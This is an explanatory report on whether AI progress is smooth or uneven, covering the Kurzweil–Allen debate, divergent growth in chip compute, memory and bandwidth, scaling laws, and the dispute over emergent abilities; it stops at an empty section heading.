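# Is AI progress smooth or uneven, and which scientific breakthroughs does it still need?

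## The question: steady hardware trends or scientific breakthroughs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. Its progress depends on hardware, chiefly the chips that carry out the calculations, and on ideas about what to calculate. Chips have improved for decades at rates regular enough to chart and project into the future, but nobody has a comparable chart for ideas. Whether AI advances smoothly or unevenly depends a good deal on how much it needs from each.

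In October 2011, MIT Technology Review published an exchange on this question that is clearer than most later discussions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by about 2029. By 2045, he expected a "singularity", a period of technological change too fast for unaided people to follow. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves thought even 2045 was too early for human-level AI.

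### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Kurzweil published the 2029 forecast in 1999 and stood by it in a 2024 book, according to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He explained his reasoning in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He started from Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 24 months. Kurzweil thought transistor counts were too narrow a measure, so he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

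Kurzweil used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed amount. A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval, makes a straight line on this scale. If y doubles every T years, then y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), so log y = log y₀ + (t/T) · log 2, which is linear in t. The line for Kurzweil's machines curved upward because the doubling time shrank. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

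His explanation was a feedback loop. Let V be the speed that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to V because better computers help engineers to design the next ones. Then W grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate rises too. (The formula that Kurzweil printed for this last case is really the exponential of t squared, which is slower than the "double exponential" he wanted. His starting equations do give a double exponential if one solves them.)

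Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But integrated circuits were by his count the fifth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and each successor had taken over as the previous technology reached its limits. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and extended it to DNA sequencing, communications and, ultimately, evolution since the first cells.

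To compare computers with minds, he estimated the brain's capacity as 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second in each connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His curve predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He remarked that even a large error in the brain estimate would shift the date only a little. This is true under his fitted formula, where a brain that requires a thousand times more computing delays the date by eight or nine years. The date is much more sensitive to the curve. If the doubling time had gone back to two years in 2000, $1,000 would not buy the original estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second until around 2046.

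Better hardware does not supply the software a machine needs, and Kurzweil agreed that the hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain, first by scanning thin slices of frozen tissue and later, around 2030, by using robots the size of blood cells. He mentioned more briefly that people could train large artificial neural networks to understand language, and that computers would then read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the second decade of the century.

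### Allen and Greaves's reply, and the rejoinder

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a post on the blog Al Fin, reprints long extracts from both 2011 articles. In those extracts, Allen and Greaves first object that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes past rates of progress, and that such laws "will work until they don't" (*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). Their more serious objection is that a singularity needs much smarter programs, while faster processors, more memory and quicker connections only run existing programs faster. They argued that nobody could write the smarter programs without first understanding the foundations of human cognition.

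*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, outlines the argument step by step. In this outline, the necessary software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves had to rule out all three before 2045. They argued that understanding would come too slowly because science advances irregularly, citing discoveries such as long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use. They thought duplication would fail because a scan of the brain's parts is no help without knowledge of how those parts behave. They also saw no sign that AI research was close to building an equivalent from scratch, or that it was speeding up.

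All of this rested on what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. Neither side put the brake into an equation, but it would fit easily into Kurzweil's model, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, W. If each addition is harder than the last, so that the growth rate of W is proportional to W raised to some power below one, W grows only like a power of time instead of exponentially. Exponentially rising spending can restore plain exponential growth, but only while somebody keeps paying for it. So the two sides disagree about how fast new ideas get harder to find, which could in principle be measured.

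Kurzweil replied within days, complaining that his critics had cited only the 2001 essay. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) says his earlier writings had already drawn the objection that hardware may grow exponentially while software is "stuck in the mud", and that he wrote his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* to answer this and similar objections.

He compared the law to those that describe gases. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the pressure and temperature of the whole gas follow precise laws. In the same way, he argued, single research projects are unpredictable while price and capacity follow smooth paths. A gas behaves regularly because it has an enormous number of molecules, none of which matters much. The analogy may therefore fit chip manufacture, which has thousands of small improvements a year. But if AI software depends on a handful of large ideas per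 generation, there are too few of them to average out into a smooth trend.

Kurzweil replied to "until they don't" that Allen had confused a single technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, and as that limit approached, researchers put more effort into a replacement. I think this point matters more to the exchange than anything about brains, because Kurzweil's law requires a breakthrough every time an S-curve flattens. It assumes that researchers will find one in time because they need it. His evidence was four transitions between computing hardware technologies, where everyone agreed on what counted as better. That is a short record for concluding that the missing ideas in AI will also arrive on time.

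Kurzweil also disputed how complicated the brain is. He argued that its design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, so its 100 trillion connections must come largely from repeated patterns. He may be right, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short proof can take centuries to find. Kurzweil himself acknowledged that the path from genome to brain is not straightforward and that experience later adds a great deal of information.

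### What has happened since

Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that turns one list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, or codes for the words of a text) into another. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. These factors are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them.

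A network's weights are set by training, not chosen by a programmer. A program repeatedly shows the network an example, calculates the loss, which measures the error in the network's prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a network trained this way on text to predict each next word or piece of a word. Its loss on a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, one half gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

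One way to check the 2011 forecasts is to revisit Allen and Greaves's examples of how brittle AI was. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game. Medical programs with detailed knowledge of the human body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. One reader at the time, in the discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, suspected that once an AI could make the tightrope inference, human-level AI ("Strong AI") would not be far off. Language models now routinely make such inferences, and the same model can write software, translate and explain a blood test. People still disagree about whether the reader was right that human-level AI would soon follow.

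Developers built these systems without a science of cognition and without duplicating a brain. They built them from scratch, the route in the AI Impacts outline for which Allen and Greaves had offered the least argument. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected in the same month that people can model systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, but the method that succeeded was training on text, which also produces a working system whose makers cannot explain most of what goes on inside it.

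Kurzweil was only partly right. He also favored the brain as the route to AI, although an idea he mentioned in passing, networks that learn language and then read everything, describes what happened fairly well. Language models needed new algorithms as well as faster chips, including the transformer, the 2017 network design that most of them use. Allen and Greaves had said that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that part of their case has held up rather well.

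Neither 2029 nor 2045 has arrived, so both dates remain open. The economist John Quiggin thinks the argument has changed little. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book as a comment on current debates, and its subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, forever 20 years away. AI Impacts made a perhaps more useful criticism of Allen and Greaves's original article, which described progress as slow and the distance as great but gave no comparable measures of either. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether slow progress will cover the distance by a given year. Claims that progress is fast need the same measures.

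### Uneven in what sense?

Measuring requires some care about words, because people who call AI progress uneven may have quite different things in mind.

People who call AI progress uneven may mean that it has plateaus and jumps over time. On a linear scale, steady exponential growth can look like a sudden jump. Kurzweil's example was the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later, the same fourfold growth took it from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and it seemed to come from nowhere. A logarithmic scale, however, can hide a real jump. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by more than fourteen orders of magnitude over the twentieth century, so a machine ten times better than anything before it would look like a wobble.

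Progress may also be uneven across abilities. A system that solves hard mathematics problems may be unable to clear a kitchen table, so any single figure for "AI progress" depends on which tasks it includes.

The inputs to AI progress may also be uneven, since chips improve on a fairly regular schedule and new ideas arrive irregularly. Most of the 2011 exchange was about this unevenness, which doesn't determine whether AI abilities improve in jumps. Many small ideas can add up to a smooth trend even if they arrive irregularly, and steady hardware growth can produce a sudden ability if a task has several steps and a system must get all of them right.

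In this report, a discontinuity is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate, on a stated measure. If scores on a test have been rising by two points a year and one system gains twenty, that is ten years of progress at once. A breakthrough is a new idea that produces a large gain that neither more compute nor refining existing methods would have produced at the time. Either can occur without the other. A company that suddenly spends a hundred times more than its rivals on one training run may cause a discontinuity without any new idea, and a breakthrough may cause no discontinuity if it works poorly at first and engineers improve it over a decade.

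### From chips to abilities

Several steps connect Kurzweil's curve to a machine's abilities. Better chips, and more money to buy them, give developers more compute. More compute and data lower a model's loss. A lower loss tends to bring new abilities, which researchers measure with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A new idea can change any of these steps. For example, it can let developers reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, or draw an ability out of a model without changing its loss.

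Steady growth in hardware does not guarantee steady growth in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Yet Thompson and colleagues (2022), as reported in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, found that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, with each doubling of hardware adding about the same amount of performance. Whether gains look linear or exponential also depends on the unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in points is exponential growth in odds.

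Hardware progress is also less uniform than a single curve suggests. Allen and Greaves grouped memory, processing power and bus speed (the rate at which data travels between a computer's parts) as things Kurzweil could more or less count on. These have grown at different rates, and a chip that calculates faster than its data can arrive is idle much of the time.

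## How computing power, memory and bandwidth grow at different rates

An AI chip has arithmetic units, which multiply and add, and memory, which holds the model's weights. Large models need many chips, connected by links that carry data between them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, measured in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second, or TB/s. Arithmetic, memory and links all improve exponentially, but at different rates, so the gaps between them become large within a decade or two.

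### What a single chip can do

Even the speed of arithmetic has more than one growth rate. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates 36% a year for 16-bit numbers, which take up 16 binary digits each. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and as a rough rule halving the digits doubles the speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that raw machine-learning performance has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Shorter numbers probably explain most of the difference. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the digits twice, which makes chips about four times as fast, or 15% a year over ten years. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025, since common formats had already shrunk from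 32 bits to 8 or 4. If so, part of the seemingly steady growth in chip speed came from a gain that developers could make only once.

Buyers care more about performance per dollar. From the sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip, Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. The prices are partly estimates, because most of these chips have no single list price. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest designer. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years. Performance per dollar therefore rises unevenly, and looks smooth mostly because people plot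 it across several generations of chips.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over two decades of server hardware, peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, that compounds to factors of about 60,000, 100 and 30. The memory capacity of a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports slower memory growth, with capacity and bandwidth each doubling about every four years.

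Bandwidth in the last few generations has exceeded both estimates. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 moves 2.0 TB/s and its H100 of 2022 moves 3.35 TB/s, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. The B200 of 2024 moves 8 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so bandwidth grew fourfold in four years. Memory capacity stayed at 80 gigabytes (GB) from the A100 to the H100, then rose to 180 GB. Links between chips went from 600 to 900 GB per second, counting both directions. In Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack, which joins 72 chips, each chip has 900 GB per second in each direction, according to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), or 1,800 counting both.

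| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed per chip, 16-bit | 1.36x | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| Arithmetic speed per chip, shrinking formats | 1.6x | 1.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Memory capacity per chip | 1.2x to 1.4x | 2 to 4 years | Gholami and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.2x to 1.3x | 3 to 4 years | Gholami and colleagues; Epoch AI |
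| Links between chips | 1.2x | 4 years | Gholami and colleagues |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3x | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.2x | 6 months | Epoch AI |

The bottom two rows grow so much faster than the others because companies keep buying more chips.

### What growth in training compute consists of

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the chip speed, number of chips and length of training runs for the largest models since 2018. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53, while total training compute grew by a factor of 4.17, with a likely range of 3.7 to 4.6. (The three factors multiply to only 3.6 because some models lack one or more of the figures. For models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year.) On a log scale, more chips account for about 40%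 of the growth in the product, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates slightly faster growth in training compute, about fivefold a year. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Higher spending appears to account for most of this growth in training compute. More chips, longer runs and faster chips all cost more, so the simplest way to separate money from technology is to divide the growth in training compute by the growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figures for growth in performance per dollar range from 1.35 times a year, which it uses in its work on the length of training runs, to the 1.49 given above. These figures imply that spending on the largest runs grew about 2.8 to 3.1 times a year, which is 72% to 79% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. The estimate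 is rough, partly because developers have also learned to keep their chips busier.

Company accounts give similar numbers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although both figures include the cost of running models for customers.

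Kurzweil's curve measured calculations per dollar, so it covers only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Anyone who extrapolates the trend in training compute is mostly assuming that budgets will keep growing at the same rate, which Moore's law doesn't predict.

### The memory wall and the roofline rule

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee asked what would happen if arithmetic kept improving faster than memory. In their example, which Gholami and colleagues retell, a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and has to fetch the other 20% from main memory. One operation in five needs a fetch, so if each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, the processor waits for memory however fast its arithmetic is. Wulf and McKee called this the memory wall. They also noticed that when two quantities grow exponentially at different rates,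 the gap between them grows exponentially too. According to figures from Gholami and colleagues, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has grown about 600-fold in twenty years.

Whether memory bandwidth limits a program depends on how many operations it does with each byte it loads. Gholami and colleagues showed this by running two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on an ordinary Intel processor. BERT processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has to load its weights again for each token. GPT-2 took much longer than the base version of BERT, which is about the same size and needs about as many operations.

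Engineers put this in a formula that they call the roofline rule:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. To generate a token with a model of 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, the chip reads every weight once and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. Reading 70 billion bytes takes 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. The 140 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units could support about 14,000 tokens a second. The program does 2 operations per byte, but the chip needs about 600 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it runs at a third of one percent of its peak speed.

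The remedy is batching, or generating tokens for many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so with B users it does 2B operations per byte. At around 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Each user still gets 48 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 14,000 in total. Adding more users beyond that point slows everyone down without increasing the total.

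Real chips fall short of this because each user also needs a separate cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. In the example, the weights fill 70 of the H100's 80 GB, leaving 10 GB for caches. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates a cache of about 265 MB for an 8,500-token conversation with Kimi K2.6, an open model whose design compresses the cache. At that size, only about 36 users would fit, so the chip would run out of memory capacity long before its arithmetic units were busy.

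Providers get around this by spreading a model over many chips. Epoch AI calculates that an NVL72 rack running Kimi K2.6 can serve enough users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, about 870 if each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. It does this partly by reading new prompts while it generates answers to old ones, when the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic and little memory traffic, because the model processes all the tokens together. Providers can also have a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass over its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Theory still overstates performance. In a comparison with 111 measured runs, Epoch AI found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The bandwidth figure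 also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data.

On specification sheets, computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 1.5 times as many operations per second as the GB200 rack before it, with the same memory bandwidth. The comparison between the H100 and the B200 is less clear. The B200 does 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or about 1,100 for every byte it can load, nearly twice the H100's ratio on 8-bit numbers. But a byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the number of operations available per weight has hardly changed. If developers can store weights in 4 bits without harming the model, memory bandwidth limits the B200 no more than it did the H100.

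Across all AI chips, bandwidth has recently grown faster than arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth shipped since 2022 has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, against 3.4 for computing capacity. Epoch AI also reports that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Manufacturers and buyers have evidently responded to the bandwidth shortage, as Kurzweil would have predicted, but they haven't removed it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats memory as the main constraint on running these models, and notes that fetching data from main memory takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from the chip itself. It forecasts that future gains will come more from reducing data movement than from adding FLOP/s.

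### What could bend the curves

Training avoids most of the memory wall because it works on enormous batches, as Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* points out. It is limited more by the links between chips, which have improved the least. Each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips must combine their results before the next adjustment of the weights. Adding chips shortens the calculation between these exchanges but doesn't shorten the exchanges to match, so communication takes up a growing share of the run. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) expects delays and coordination between chips to become the largest overhead as models spread over more of them. Faster links are one answer, and doing more arithmetic is another. During training, a developer can store only some of a network's intermediate results and recalculate the rest when needed. Gholami and colleagues say this can cut the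 memory for those results by up to a factor of five with 20% more compute, a worthwhile trade when compute grows faster than memory.

A shortage of memory chips is a more immediate problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI judged that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on making AI chips in late 2025, and prices spiked in early 2026. Memory's share of spending on AI-chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. AI already used more than 90% of all HBM in 2025, so AI companies can't get much more of it by outbidding other customers. The manufacturers have to make more, either in new factories or by making less memory for phones and cars. LongPort, a broker's news feed, reports that one analyst thinks the bottleneck is moving from power and data centers back to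 chips and memory.

Power has so far grown with demand. A chip draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centers had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity of a single site doubled every seven months over much the same period. These figures imply that computing per watt grows about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI reports for leading chips. That gain is far too small to offset the growth in the number of chips. The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An earlier record holder, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

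Financing could plausibly limit spending on sums like these. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing spending at that pace. But in August, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

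Growth in computing power already shows signs of slowing. The computing capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, although Epoch AI cautions that this isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Leading developers can expand their computing power faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5 times, they would use all of it in about three years. Training also competes with customer use for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to produce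 them, though it called the estimate highly uncertain.

Even with unlimited chips and money, there would be a limit to how long a training run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and must choose the chips and methods when the run begins. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips and methods. If the run lasts d years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the useful compute is proportional to d × e^(−rd), which is greatest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate. If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, the largest would reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

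If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error takes about 90 times the compute. At the slower rate, and with unchanged algorithms, each halving would take about four and a half years instead of a little over three. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would make the trend depend even more on spending.

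## Why steady scaling can produce sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a large language model's loss fairly well before they train it, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, while performance on particular tasks can improve gradually or suddenly.

### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model, the amount of training data and the compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

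L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero while E stays constant, so researchers call the sum of those two terms the reducible loss.

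Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Total compute C is therefore about 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first widely used answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of weights reduced the loss by about 5%. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with the number of weights fixed, changed the loss by a few percent at most. They advised developers to use most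 of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times as much compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. In one method, they trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute and looked for the size with the lowest loss, repeating this for nine compute budgets. From this and two other methods, they estimated that weights and tokens should grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

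Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which developers reduce over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that also attributes the disagreement to the small size of the models and a decision to leave some weights out of the count. The paper treats the correction as an efficiency gain in its own right. For a couple of years, developers relied on a very smooth curve and built models that were too large for their data.

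The scaling law's constants are less certain than its shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published fit described it poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, nevertheless counts the main result as reproduced. Many developers now deliberately depart from it. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per weight, while Meta's smallest Llama 3 model had about 1,875. The same training compute could have produced a larger model with a lower loss, but the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

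### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer always divides the compute budget in the best way, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own models, a is about 0.34 and b about 0.28, so the exponent is about −0.154. With ten times the compute, 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of the reducible loss remains. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute, and halving it twice takes about 8,100 times. These numbers are sensitive to the exponent: each halving would take about 200 times the compute at −0.13 and about 47 times at −0.18.

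Training compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so with an exponent of −0.154, the reducible loss of the largest models falls by about a fifth each year. This progress is steady but sounds unimpressive. Suppose E is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues assume for their data, and a model has a total loss of 2.5. Ten times the compute reduces the total loss to 2.32. The typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token rises from 8.2% to 9.8%.

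Any explanation of how large models became useful must show how a small change in the average can matter so much for particular tasks.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

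A model's failure at a task may not mean that a breakthrough is missing. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly eight times as much as the largest GPT-3 used.

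In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p^50.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
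|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When accuracy per step rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, the success rate on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. A small test exaggerates the effect. A system that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so a researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

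Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from which Wei and colleagues took many of their examples, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough rule.

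Strict scoring makes a curve steeper, but it doesn't explain the whole jump. If the loss on each step of the 50-step task fell at the same rate as the average reducible loss, going from 95% to 99% accuracy per step would take about 40,000 times the compute. At the present rate of growth, that is more than seven years, which nobody would call sudden. A jump within a tenfold increase in compute requires the errors on that particular task to fall much faster than the average loss. (Better training methods can reduce them too, and real systems sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

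One can also reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that the strict score is often the one that matters in practice. A program with one wrong line in fifty may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task would treat a system that succeeds 61% of the time differently from one that succeeds 8% of the time, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly between them. Other work allows partial credit. A translation with a few clumsy sentences is still useful, so the value of translation systems probably rises more gradually.

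I think both sides are partly right. The jump in usefulness is real, but someone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted it, so the choice of measure matters for forecasting. In the table, the number of steps a system can complete half the time rises tenfold whenever its error rate per step falls tenfold, with no threshold.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also appear on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer from a list. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think Schaeffer and colleagues' work fully dispels the idea of emergence.

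### Abrupt changes that scoring does not explain

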